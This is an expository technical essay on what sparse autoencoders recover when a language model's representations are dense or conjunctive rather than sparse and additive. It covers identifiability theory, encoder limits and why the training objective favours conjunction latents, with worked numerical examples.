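# What sparse autoencoders return when a model's representations are dense and mixed

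## Sparse dictionaries and mixed codes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a learned list, which can contain millions. Researchers then look for the meaning of each direction. One may enter the sum whenever the text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, another when a piece of code has a security hole. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies what trained networks compute and how. It caught on partly because individual neurons are poor units of explanation. A neuron in a language model is often polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things.

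The method rests on the assumption that only a few properties are active in the larger network on any one input, and that each adds its own direction to the total. Neuroscientists have long described a different pattern in the cortex, where a cell may respond to several variables at once and its response to a combination may not equal the sum of its responses to the parts. How far language models work that way is an open question. Nothing in an SAE's training checks the assumption, so it returns a dictionary whether or not the assumption is true. It therefore matters what the dictionary contains when the assumption is false, and whether anyone could tell from looking at it that the assumption had failed.

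### How the decomposition works

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. Call it x. An SAE converts x into a longer list z, most of whose entries are zero, and then converts z back into an approximation of x, written x̂. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) gives the basic form, here in slightly simpler notation:

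z = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

The encoder E and the decoder D are matrices, and b and c are constant vectors. Training determines all four. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of z is a latent. A latent's row in E determines which activations switch it on, and its column in D, called an atom, is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The atoms make up the dictionary. The residual, x − x̂, is what the reconstruction misses.

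Training minimises the sum of two costs:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₙ|)

The first term is the squared length of the residual. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to total latent activity and so pushes most latents to zero. The constant λ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up for sparsity. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the penalty also shrinks the latents that should be active, so their activations are too small.

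A common alternative replaces the penalty with TopK, which keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) describes this as selecting k vectors from the dictionary and reconstructing the input from their weighted sum. Later variants let the count differ from input to input, or learn a separate threshold for each latent, but they keep the weighted sum. The L0 is the average number of latents active per input. TopK fixes it in advance, while with the L1 penalty the researcher influences it by adjusting λ. In both cases the researcher largely decides how sparse the description will be, so a low L0 is not a finding about the network.

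In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. On an average token, fewer than 300 latents were active, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations, leaving up to about a third in the residual. In the largest SAE, about 65 percent of the latents were dead, meaning that they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. Templeton and colleagues call the latents "features", as many papers do, but it is better to keep the two words apart. A feature is a property that the network itself represents, a latent is whatever the SAE has learned, and whether the two match is in dispute.

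This method comes from vision research. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field modelled a patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of basis functions, which correspond to atoms. They conjectured that any natural image needs only a few functions from a large set. Their objective had the same two parts, squared error and a penalty for spreading activity over many coefficients. They first tested the method on artificial images built from sparse components, and it recovered those components. On patches of landscape photographs, it learned small, oriented, edge-like functions that closely resemble what simple cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. Their algorithm found each image's coefficients by repeated adjustment, whereas an SAE computes z in a single pass through E.

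Olshausen and Field also compared the coefficients with those from untrained, random basis functions. Kurtosis, which is high when most values are near zero and a few are large, was 20 after training and 7.0 before. They noted that even the random functions gave a peaked distribution, because the fitting procedure makes coefficients sparse. Sparse coefficients alone are therefore weak evidence of sparse structure in the data, and the improvement over a random dictionary is stronger evidence.

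### Many neurons active, or many features

The case for using this recipe inside neural networks goes back to a 2022 report by Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained toy networks to pass a set of features through a layer with fewer dimensions than features. When each feature was rarely active, the networks stored more features than the layer had dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes this regime as one with far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features. SAEs assume this kind of code, called a superposed sparse code.

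Shi and colleagues work out how a layer of two neurons can hold three features in this way. The three feature directions are 120 degrees apart, and the features never take negative values. If one feature is active with strength t, projecting the activation onto the three directions gives t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU then sets the negative values to zero, which recovers all three features exactly. If two features are active at strength t, the same readout gives t/2, t/2 and 0, which are the right features at half strength. If all three are equally active, the directions cancel and the activation is the zero vector, the same as when no feature is active, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

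The density of neural activity is different from the density of features, and one can fall as the other rises. Suppose two neurons represent three features with directions (1, 0), (−½, 0.87) and (−½, −0.87). Both neurons are active when only the second feature is active, but both are inactive when all three features are equally active, because the three directions sum to zero.

Sparse features and sparse neural activity are easy to confuse because "dense" and "sparse" can describe either features or neurons. A typical activation vector in a language model has few zero entries, but this is no objection to SAEs. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a model may use relatively few features on an input and still activate many more neurons, because of superposition. In neuroscience, sparseness usually refers to the cells. *A Sparse Coding Model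 with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* distinguishes population sparseness, where few neurons are active at any moment, from lifetime sparseness, where each neuron responds to few stimuli. A recording of dense cortical activity therefore does not show how many variables that activity encodes at the time.

The threat to the SAE is feature density, or how often each feature is present. The smallest example in Shi and colleagues stores two features in one neuron, whose activity is the first feature minus the second. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The positive part of the activity gives the first feature and the negative part gives the second, except when both are present and cancel. This readout recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance. The share is 99 percent when each feature is present on 1 percent of inputs, 89 percent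 at 10 percent and 67 percent at 25 percent. At 50 percent it is zero, no better than always guessing the average.

Density can cause problems even without crowding. In a dense additive code, many variables are active at once and each adds its own direction, though the layer may have more dimensions than it needs. Suppose a layer of 100 neurons represents 60 yes-or-no variables along 60 perpendicular directions, and each variable is true half of the time. A linear probe (a weighted sum of the neurons, fitted to predict a chosen property) could recover every variable perfectly. But about 30 are true on a typical input, so an SAE with an L0 of 10 cannot use a separate latent for each. It has to use latents that stand for several variables together, or leave part of the activation in the residual. This happens both because the code is dense and because the L0 is set too low for it.

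### Two properties and their interaction

The other half of the assumption is that contributions add. Two yes-or-no properties, such as "the text is in French" and "the text is a question", are enough to show what happens when contributions do not add. We can average a network's activations separately over texts with neither property, only the first, only the second, and both. In a conjunctive code, the response to a combination is not the sum of the responses to its parts. The table gives the four averages for an additive code with two coordinates and for a conjunctive code with three.

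| Group | Additive code | Conjunctive code |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| First only | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |
| Second only | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| Both | (1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Interaction vector | (0, 0) | (0, 0, −2) |

The interaction vector in the last row is the average for both properties, minus the average for the first only, minus the average for the second only, plus the average for neither. We add the last term because each of the two subtracted averages includes that baseline. For the additive code, the interaction vector is (1, 1) − (1, 0) − (0, 1) + (0, 0) = (0, 0). For the conjunctive code, it is (1, 1, 0) − (1, 0, 1) − (0, 1, 1) + (0, 0, 0) = (0, 0, −2).

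The third coordinate of the conjunctive code is the exclusive-or of the two properties, which is 1 when exactly one of them holds. A linear readout, which multiplies each coordinate by a fixed weight and adds up the results, can detect exclusive-or by using that coordinate alone. No linear readout can detect it from the additive code. The readout would have to score the two single-property groups, (1, 0) and (0, 1), above some threshold and the other two, (0, 0) and (1, 1), below it. But (1, 0) + (0, 1) equals (0, 0) + (1, 1), so the two pairs of scores have the same total for any weights, which is impossible if both scores in one pair are above the threshold and both in the other are below it.

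The same reasoning holds in any number of dimensions, so a zero interaction vector always rules out a linear readout of exclusive-or, but a nonzero one does not guarantee that such a readout exists. For example, a neuron that saturates might average 0 for inputs with neither property, 1 for inputs with only the first, 1 for inputs with only the second, and 1 for inputs with both. Its interaction is −1, yet no threshold on it separates inputs with one property from inputs with both. Almost any curvature in a network's response will produce some interaction, so the interaction's size and direction matter more than whether it is present.

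Neuroscientists distinguish between linear and nonlinear mixed selectivity in single cells. A cell with linear mixed selectivity responds to several variables, and the responses add. With nonlinear mixed selectivity they do not add, and *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* defines it as a statistical interaction effect. Its extreme form is the "grandmother cell", which fires for one combination of features but for none of them alone. In *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020) treat conjunctive coding as another name for nonlinear mixed selectivity. Much of the interest goes back to 2013, when Rigotti and colleagues used recordings from monkeys to show that nonlinear mixing spreads population activity over more dimensions and so allows a linear readout to make more classifications.

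*From sensory to perceptual manifolds* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a toy network to show where the extra dimension comes from. Two of its three neurons each receive one input, and the third receives both. If the third neuron just adds its inputs, the four combinations form a flat parallelogram. If it then applies a ReLU to the sum, the parallelogram twists out of the plane and exclusive-or becomes linearly separable. Applying a nonlinearity to each input separately is not enough. Algebraically, the twist is a product term. If a and b are the two properties, the third coordinate in the table is a + b − 2ab. The −2ab is the only non-additive term, and it is the source of the −2 in the interaction vector.

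Linear mixing changes much less. Rotating the additive code by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both properties, but the interaction vector is still zero and rotating back restores the original code. Shi and colleagues use this case to show that polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. Polysemantic neurons are not evidence of a conjunctive code either. An additive code also retains the information about exclusive-or. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* notes that a nonlinear decoder could recover it from cells that each respond to only one of the two variables, so the additive and conjunctive codes differ in how much computation they require of the decoder.

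An SAE's own nonlinearity complicates inferring the network's code from the dictionary. On the additive code, a latent that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is positive when both properties are present and zero otherwise. So a conjunction latent, one that fires only when two or more properties occur together, can appear even though the network stores the properties separately and adds them.

The second complication is that whether a code is "conjunctive" depends on which properties are listed. If exclusive-or is added to the list as a third feature, the conjunctive code in the table becomes additive, with one direction for each of the three features. Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) do this in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, where their models treat each neuron's firing rate as a linear combination of colour, shape and the exclusive-or of the two. A dictionary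 could likewise include an atom for exclusive-or, but covering every interaction could take too many atoms. Two properties have one possible interaction, while ten have 1,013, counting every combination of two or more. Exclusive-or can also be too dense for a sparse dictionary. If two independent properties each hold half of the time, their exclusive-or also holds half of the time. If each holds on 1 percent of inputs, their exclusive-or holds on about 2 percent, and a sparse dictionary could accommodate it.

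A code can therefore be conjunctive and sparse, or additive and dense. Panzeri, Macke and colleagues (2015) observe in their review *Neural population coding* that sparse activity and nonlinear mixing can coexist in neural populations and may even work best together. They mean that few neurons are active, however, and a claim about the number of active features would need a separate argument. Shi and colleagues point out another difference between the experiments and the toy models of superposition. Analyses of mixed selectivity give every task variable a value on every trial, while the toy models leave most features at zero.

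### The strong feature hypothesis

Most people who work on language models accept the weak claim that some concepts correspond to directions. The strong claim, that all concepts do, is a much larger step. Shi and colleagues credit Sharkey and colleagues with separating the two claims, and report counterexamples to the strong one in some models. The strong feature hypothesis goes slightly further. It holds that everything a network represents is a direction, and that each direction has a single meaning a person could understand on its own. If that were true, a large enough dictionary would completely describe what the network represents, and the residual would indicate that the dictionary was still too small.

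Published work rarely states the hypothesis this bluntly, but some comes close. Templeton and colleagues base their approach on the idea that networks represent meaningful concepts as directions, with more concepts than dimensions, and they say that a small set of active latents "explains" the activation on a given token. They are careful to present dictionary learning as the natural method for someone who believes this premise, and they call their set of latents incomplete.

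Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) argue for the premise itself in *From superposition to sparse codes*. They use the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky's definition, under which a representation is superpositional if the vector for "A and B" is the sum of the vectors for A and for B. To test this, they gave an image network a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both, and found that the first two activation vectors added up to approximately the third. Photographs of a dog, a cat and the two together gave a similar result. Over ten further examples, the effect was statistically significant in the network's activations but not in the raw pixels.

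This is good evidence that activations are roughly additive for separate objects in the same scene, but weaker evidence that they are exactly additive. The test used cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors. When two vectors have a cosine of 0.9, the part of one that is perpendicular to the other is still 44 percent as long as the whole vector. The test also has no term for an image with neither object, so it does not compute an interaction vector. Elephants and balls are easy cases because neither changes what the other is, and a harder test would use "not" and "good" in one sentence.

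Doubts about the strong hypothesis start with how researchers have gathered evidence for it. They look for directions with clear meanings and find many, which shows that such directions exist but is little evidence about the rest of the activation. A larger dictionary won't resolve these doubts, because a dictionary with one atom for every recorded activation would reconstruct them all perfectly without explaining anything. Even in a much smaller dictionary, extra atoms can make the description worse. A network that stored a playing card as a suit plus a rank would need 17 directions. A dictionary with 52 atoms could assign one to each card, which would hide the fact that the network stores suit and rank separately.

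A network may also be able to do some things without representing them. A chess program that searches millions of positions may store a number for how good its chosen move is, while the reasons for the choice exist only in the search. If parts of a language model work like this, some of its abilities have no feature for a dictionary to find. Where a network does use separate intermediate variables, some may resemble a loop counter, which has a precise role in the computation but corresponds to nothing in the text. Such variables would contradict the claim that each feature has a single graspable meaning, but not the claim that representations are sparse sums of features.

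How much this matters depends on what the SAE is used for. Finding some of the properties that a model represents requires only the weak claim and enough sparsity for the method to work. Concluding from a complete list of latents that a model represents nothing dangerous requires the strong claim, and also that the residual contains nothing important.

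## When theory says the true dictionary can be recovered

Even if a network's activations are sums of a few feature directions, an SAE could return the wrong dictionary for two reasons. The activations might fit several dictionaries equally well, so that no method could identify the right one, or they might fit only one and the SAE might fail to find it. Mathematicians studied the uniqueness problem before anyone trained SAEs on language models, and their conditions show how dense representations can be before the theory no longer guarantees a unique dictionary.

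### When a sparse code is unique

The simplest case is a known dictionary D. An activation is x = Dz, where the code z lists how active each feature is, and z is k-sparse if at most k of its entries are nonzero. If two different k-sparse codes gave the same x, their difference would have at most 2k nonzero entries, and D would map it to zero. Some set of at most 2k atoms, the columns of D, would then be linearly dependent. The spark of D is the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent, so if the spark is greater than 2k, no two k-sparse codes give the same activation.

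The previous section's three directions, (1, 0), (−½, 0.87) and (−½, −0.87), are 120 degrees apart. No two are parallel, but all three sum to zero, so the spark is 3. One active feature is always identifiable, because 3 is greater than 2. Guaranteeing the same for two active features would take a spark of at least 5, and here the codes (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) both give (½, 0.87). An SAE's codes cannot be negative, which removes this ambiguity, so the spark condition is sufficient but not necessary.

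In a layer with d dimensions, any d + 1 vectors are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most d + 1 and the guarantee covers at most d/2 active features. It can cover far fewer. If a dictionary has atoms for queens, hearts, and the queen of hearts, and the third is the sum of the first two, the spark is at most 3 and the guarantee covers only one active feature. Computing the spark of a large dictionary is intractable in general, but it is at least 1 + 1/μ, where μ is the largest absolute cosine between any two atoms. A μ of 0.1 therefore guarantees uniqueness for up to five active features. Nobody knows whether the features of a language model have low enough overlap to pass this test, because applying it requires their true directions.

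### Learning the dictionary as well

An SAE has to learn D along with the codes. Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that the same spark condition is enough to determine both, given sufficiently varied data. Any dictionary of the same size that reconstructs every sample exactly with k-sparse codes must be the original one, apart from the order and scale of its atoms.

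The proof is short when k is 1 and needs only one sample from each feature. Another dictionary that fits the same samples must produce each one from a single atom. It cannot use the same atom for two samples, because the two original atoms would then be parallel. Its atoms therefore match the originals one to one. For larger k, samples that share the same k features span a k-dimensional subspace, and the other dictionary needs k atoms that span the same subspace. The overlaps among many such subspaces then determine the individual atoms.

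This argument uses a lot of data. In one version, Hillar and Sommer draw k + 1 random samples for every possible set of k features. That is 2,240 samples for 16 features and k = 3, but about 3 × 10²⁴ for 1,000 features and k = 10. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) cites results in which far fewer samples suffice, roughly r log r for r features when the number active is of order √r. Those results don't cover superposition, because they assume a dictionary with no more features than dimensions.

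SAEs also don't meet the theorem's conditions, because they leave a residual, their dictionaries are not the same size as the unknown set of features, and the researcher chooses the L0 without knowing the true k. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) relaxed several of these conditions in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, showing that some or all of the original atoms can be recovered from noisy data even if the dictionary fails the spark condition or the researcher overestimates its size. But noise limits the accuracy of the recovered atoms, and the SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet left a large residual.

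### Dense variables and rotated dictionaries

All of these guarantees limit how large k can be. When every variable is active on every input, whether the dictionary can be recovered depends on how the variables are distributed.

The worst case is independent Gaussian variables, which follow the bell curve, with equal variance. Two of them along perpendicular atoms produce a round cloud of points. If the atoms turn by 45 degrees and the variables are again independent Gaussians, the cloud looks exactly the same. In general, if the entries of z are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, then x = Dz is Gaussian with covariance DDᵀ. Replacing D with DR, where R is any rotation, gives

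(DR)(DR)ᵀ = DRRᵀDᵀ = DDᵀ

A Gaussian distribution is fixed by its mean and covariance, so D and DR generate data with the same distribution. No method can tell them apart, no matter how many samples it has. The axes an SAE returned for such data would reflect only its own design and initialization.

The failure here comes more from the variables being Gaussian than from their being dense. Suppose two independent variables are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. They are never zero, so they are as dense as possible, but the data sit at the four corners of a square, and rotating the atoms rotates the square. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this kind of structure to search for directions along which the data are statistically independent. It often looks for the least Gaussian directions, since a sum of independent variables is closer to Gaussian than its parts are. ICA can identify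 the atoms, up to order, sign and scale, if the variables are independent, at most one of them is Gaussian, and there are no more variables than dimensions.

A dictionary can be identifiable even when its variables are too dense for an SAE to recover it. In the previous section's 100-neuron example, the 60 yes-or-no variables are too dense for an SAE with an L0 of 10, but ICA could find all 60 directions if the variables are independent.

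A sparsity penalty can favour the wrong dictionary. The table gives the average L1 penalty for two independent variables, first with the true perpendicular atoms and then with atoms rotated by 45 degrees. In the first three rows, each variable is +1 or −1 with equal probability when active and 0 otherwise.

| Variables | True atoms | Atoms turned 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Active on 10% of inputs | 0.20 | 0.27 |
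| Active on 50% of inputs | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| Active on 100% of inputs | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| Gaussian, variance 1 | 1.60 | 1.60 |

The penalty is lowest for the true atoms when each variable is active on less than about 59 percent of inputs. Above that, it is lowest for the turned atoms, each of which represents a combination of the two variables. The threshold would be different in an example with more variables or overlapping atoms.

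ICA can't readily replace SAEs. The properties of a text are rarely independent (a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge makes a mention of San Francisco more likely), and if a network has more features than neurons, no set of weighted sums can separate all the features.

### When a network has reason to add

The results so far assume that x = Dz. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, asked when training would produce activations of that form. They analyse a classification task in which the correct label probabilities are given by weighted sums of hidden variables, passed through a softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. The network receives only inputs that encode these variables in a tangled but reversible way, and it has to compute activations from which a linear readout can predict the labels.

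Whether a network encodes the hidden variables linearly depends on how many independent weighted sums of them the labels use. If the layer before the readout has at least that many neurons, every network that minimises the loss encodes the hidden variables linearly, apart from a component that the readout ignores. If it has fewer, the best encoding is nonlinear except in special coincidences. Zhou and Klindt tested this with labels that depended on eight sums. With two, four or six neurons, a nonlinear encoder reached a lower loss than a linear one for each of three distributions of the hidden variables. With eight or ten neurons, both came close to zero error.

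Too many dense variables can therefore break both parts of the SAE's assumption, because they leave no sparse description and the network may do better by combining them in some way other than addition. But the proof of the nonlinear result requires hidden variables that fill a solid region of space, as dense ones do. The theorem does not apply when at most a few variables are nonzero at once, because their values then lie on thin slices of that space.

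Zhou and Klindt prove a more encouraging theorem for sparse variables. It assumes that the labels depend on many hidden variables only through a smaller set of measurements, that at most k of the variables are nonzero at once, and that the matrix of measurements has a spark greater than 2k. If the layer has at least as many neurons as there are measurements, the trained network inherits the spark condition, and sparse coding can recover every hidden variable. They use this result to explain why SAEs work.

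The recovery theorem assumes that the labels depend only on the compressed measurements and that the network has enough neurons to represent them all. In the usual account of superposition, the network needs more features than it has neurons, so it must compress them itself. Neither theorem covers this important case when the features are exactly sparse, because the nonlinear result excludes sparse variables and the recovery result requires enough neurons.

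Their experiment also shows that learning the dictionary can become harder as more variables are active, even well within the range where the codes are unique. It used 16 hidden variables and eight neurons, with one, two or three variables active at a time. Eight random measurements of 16 variables almost always have a spark of 9, which is enough to make the codes unique in all three settings. A sparse-coding algorithm that was given the learned encoding recovered the variables almost perfectly each time. When an algorithm had to learn the dictionary from the activations alone, the average correlation between true and recovered variables was about 0.86 with one variable active, and markedly lower with two and three.

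A further theorem describes when single neurons, without any SAE, would each encode one variable. It assumes exactly as many neurons as variables, non-negative values throughout, and a preference for low activity. The match between neurons and variables was 0.994 in the standard setting, but only 0.049 when the hidden variables were equally likely to be positive or negative. Zhou and Klindt also look for evidence of this match in vision models, language models and recordings from macaque cortex.

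Language models end in a linear readout and a softmax, so the setting is plausible. But the theorems concern the layer that feeds the readout, while researchers often train SAEs on middle layers. The theorems also assume that training finds the best possible solution and that a list of true sparse variables exists. Zhou and Klindt call the second assumption the largest gap in their account and "perhaps a philosophical question".

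### Right atoms with wrong activations

Even if a unique answer exists, an SAE may not find it, because it computes its latents in a single pass. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a simplified SAE that uses the same matrix to encode and decode, with no constant vectors and no L1 penalty. They assumed that the features are independent, non-negative and equally likely to be active. Their main positive result is that as the chance of each feature being active goes to zero, an SAE whose atoms are the true feature directions becomes optimal and recovers every feature exactly. This solution is unique if the SAE has as many latents as there are features.

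At higher densities, an SAE can learn the right atoms and still return the wrong latents. In one of their examples, the first of three features has its own neuron, and the other two share a second neuron with opposite signs. The true strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, so the neurons hold 0.5 and 0.2, and the SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The strongest feature now ranks second, and the third is missing. Strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would have produced the same activation, so the network had already lost the information and a better decoder could not recover it.

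Another example uses the triangle of directions at 120 degrees, with true strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0. Again, the true strengths cannot be recovered, because strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 give the same activation. A full sparse-coding search would find this second set, which reconstructs the activation perfectly but drops the weakest feature and reduces the strength of the other two. The SAE's encoder also drops the second feature, because each latent responds to the whole activation, including the parts that other features contributed.

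Cui and colleagues state that for geometries like these, an SAE with the true directions minimises the reconstruction error at any density, but this is not true of the triangle in general. If each of the three features is 1 on half of the inputs and 0 on the rest, enlarging the weights until every reconstruction is 20 percent longer cuts the average squared error by a fifth. This objection does not affect the two examples, because in both of them different sets of strengths produce the same activation.

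Cui and colleagues' recovery theorem is hard to apply to a language model. It describes a limit in which inputs with two active features are negligibly rare compared with inputs with one. With a million features, each would have to appear on far fewer than one token in a million, yet an ordinary token has a language, a part of speech and a topic. The theorem also requires that no two feature directions form an acute angle, which is possible for at most 2d features in d dimensions. Cui and colleagues ran a synthetic test with 200 features in 20 dimensions, too many for this condition to hold. Each latent still responded to fewer features as the features became sparser, which suggests that sparsity helps even where the theorem does not apply. Neither condition is necessary for partial success, so violating them does not prove that an SAE has failed.

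### Perfect reconstruction with the wrong atoms

In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) allow the encoder and decoder to differ. They show that when there are more latents than features, an SAE can reach zero reconstruction loss without any of its directions matching a feature. In their example with four features, none of the learned encoder or decoder directions matches a feature.

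An even smaller case shows why. Let the features be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let the SAE have three atoms: (0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). If the encoder uses the same directions, the first feature alone activates the first two latents at 0.71 each, and their weighted atoms add up to exactly (1, 0). The second feature does the same with the first and third latents. The SAE reconstructs every non-negative mixture of the two features perfectly, although no atom points along either one.

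This does not contradict the uniqueness theorem of Hillar and Sommer, who compare only equally sparse codes. The three-atom SAE uses two latents for a single feature. The L1 penalty on that code would be 1.41, compared with 1 for the true atoms, and TopK with k = 1 would allow only one active latent. Good reconstruction is therefore evidence for a dictionary only if the codes are at least as sparse as the true ones, and nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's features.

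Tang and colleagues also show that training can stall. Their example has two features and two latents. One latent responds to both features and reconstructs each as (½, ½), while the other is dead. The total loss is 1 when it could be 0, but changing only the encoder or only the decoder can't lower it while the same latents stay active. They prove that such "partial minima" exist for every grouping of features an encoder could produce in which at least one latent responds to several features. They extend the argument to feature absorption, which the next section covers. Training might still escape a partial minimum, because it changes the encoder and decoder at the same time. On Llama 3.1 8B, restarting dead latents partway through training lowered the final loss, as the theory would predict.

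The mathematics again assumes that features are very sparse. Tang and colleagues approximate the real loss using the loss on each feature in isolation, and they state this approximation for cases where each of n features is active on at most 1/n of inputs. At a rate of exactly 1/n, their bound on the approximation error is as large as the worst error the SAE could make on any input, so the approximation is informative only when features are much rarer.

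Their own benchmark is far denser. It has 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, each active 1 percent of the time, or about ten per input. A TopK SAE with 16,000 latents nevertheless found 84.9 percent of the features, counting a match when the cosine exceeded 0.95. An SAE with ReLU and an L1 penalty found none. Its average best cosine was 0.205, compared with about 0.15 for 16,000 random directions. Bad solutions exist, but a given training method may or may not end up in one. Both results come from data constructed to be sparse and additive.

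### The regions an encoder can select

The choice of encoder limits which activations can switch on a latent, and *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) works out those limits for the common designs. With ReLU, a latent is active on everything to one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all others. The same holds for JumpReLU, a variant in which each latent has its own threshold. TopK keeps only the k largest latent activations, so each latent is active in a set of wedges that spread out from the origin, which suits concepts that differ in angle. TopK also gives every input the same number of latents, which suits concepts that all need the same number of dimensions.

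The test of the first limit used clusters of points in a plane, each standing for a concept. No straight line could separate one of the clusters near the origin from the rest. A latent's F1 score is 1 when it fires on every point in a concept's cluster and on no others. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached 1 on a separable cluster but never passed 0.5 on the inseparable one. The test of the second limit used five clusters in 128 dimensions, which varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 directions. TopK explained 80 percent of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than that cluster's number of directions.

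Hindupur and colleagues then designed an encoder that responds to distance from learned reference points, and it scored 1 on both clusters in the plane. This encoder also makes an assumption, that different concepts lie far apart. They cite work by others that found circular representations of weekdays in language models. Neither single directions nor a uniform number of dimensions suits these representations, so some real activations do violate the standard encoders' assumptions. However, their experiments cover only mutually exclusive concepts. In a dense additive code, many variables are present together, so an encoder that assigns each activation to the nearest cluster would have to learn a separate cluster for every combination.

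## Why the training objective rewards conjunctions, splitting and absorption

A dictionary that matches the network's features often has a higher loss than one that does not, so better training would not remove every wrong dictionary. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) point out in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that only the reconstruction error relates directly to the network, while sparsity is a proxy for interpretability. Shi and colleagues conclude that sparse reconstruction can favour dividing or merging features even when the researcher knows the true ones.

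### The cheapest code for a combination

SAEs with an L1 penalty usually keep every atom at length 1. Otherwise, training could push the penalty toward zero without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the latents and lengthening the atoms. With atoms of length 1, and the constant c set to zero for simplicity, the total latent activity needed to reconstruct an activation x exactly is at least the length of x, because a path made of several steps is never shorter than the straight line between its ends. The two are equal only if every active atom points in the same direction as x. The penalty for exact reconstruction is therefore lowest when x is encoded by a single atom pointing in its direction. Using a single such atom also minimizes the full loss, which allows some reconstruction error.

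Suppose two independent properties have perpendicular directions of length 1, and each is present with probability p. If each has its own latent, the average L1 penalty (before multiplying by λ) is 2p. Now add a third latent whose atom points halfway between the two directions. When both properties are present, the activation has length √2, or about 1.414, and the third latent can reconstruct it alone at that cost instead of 2. The other two latents fire only when their property occurs without the other, so the average penalty becomes

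2p(1 − p) + 1.414p² = 2p − 0.586p²

An SAE can compute this code in a single pass. If x₁ and x₂ are the strengths of the two properties, the three latents are ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and 1.414 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, so their losses differ only in the penalty, which is lower for the dictionary with the conjunction latent whenever p is above zero.

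The advantage shrinks as the properties become rarer. The conjunction latent reduces the penalty by 14.6 percent when each property is present on half of the inputs, by 2.9 percent at a density of 10 percent, and by 0.3 percent at 1 percent. It also reduces the L0, by 25 percent when the density is 50 percent and by 0.5 percent when it is 1 percent. A TopK SAE has no penalty to reduce, so the conjunction latent helps only on inputs that would otherwise need more than k latents.

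Correlation can have the same effect as density, because the saving is always 0.586 times the share of inputs with both properties. If two properties each appear on 1 percent of inputs, and half of the inputs with one property also have the other, a conjunction latent again saves 14.6 percent. So finding a conjunction latent in a dictionary doesn't prove that the features are dense.

A conjunction latent uses an extra atom, which could have represented something else. With λ = 0.1 and two properties each present on half of inputs, an atom for "both" lowers the average loss by about 0.014. An atom for a third property that the dictionary lacks would lower it by about 0.9 times the share of inputs with that property. The conjunction therefore lowers the loss more if the third property appears on less than about 1.6 percent of inputs. If the first two properties each have a density of 1 percent,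 the third would have to appear on fewer than about six in a million inputs.

Dense properties can thus keep rare ones out of the dictionary. Enlarging the dictionary makes room for the rare properties, but also for more conjunctions. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues therefore expect these distortions to worsen as dictionaries grow (*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). A dictionary with too few latents has a different problem, feature hedging, in which one latent mixes parts of several correlated features.

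### One latent for every combination

With n yes-or-no variables, there are at most 2ⁿ combinations, each with its own average activation. A dictionary with one atom pointing at each average can reconstruct each average with a single active latent, whether or not the variables' effects add. The only reconstruction error is then the variation around the averages.

Ten independent variables that are each true half of the time have 1,024 combinations, so a dictionary with one atom per combination has 1,024 atoms. A dictionary with one atom per variable would need only ten, but about five would be active on a typical input. If the representation is a sum of perpendicular directions of length 1, one for each true variable, switching to one atom per combination cuts the average L1 penalty from 5 to about 2.2.

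The encoder must also be able to pick out each combination. A ReLU latent can do this if the average for its combination is not a weighted average of the others. Additive codes with perpendicular directions meet this condition because their averages are the corners of a box. The conjunctive code in the first section's table also meets it, since its four averages are the corners of a tetrahedron, but some other conjunctive codes do not.

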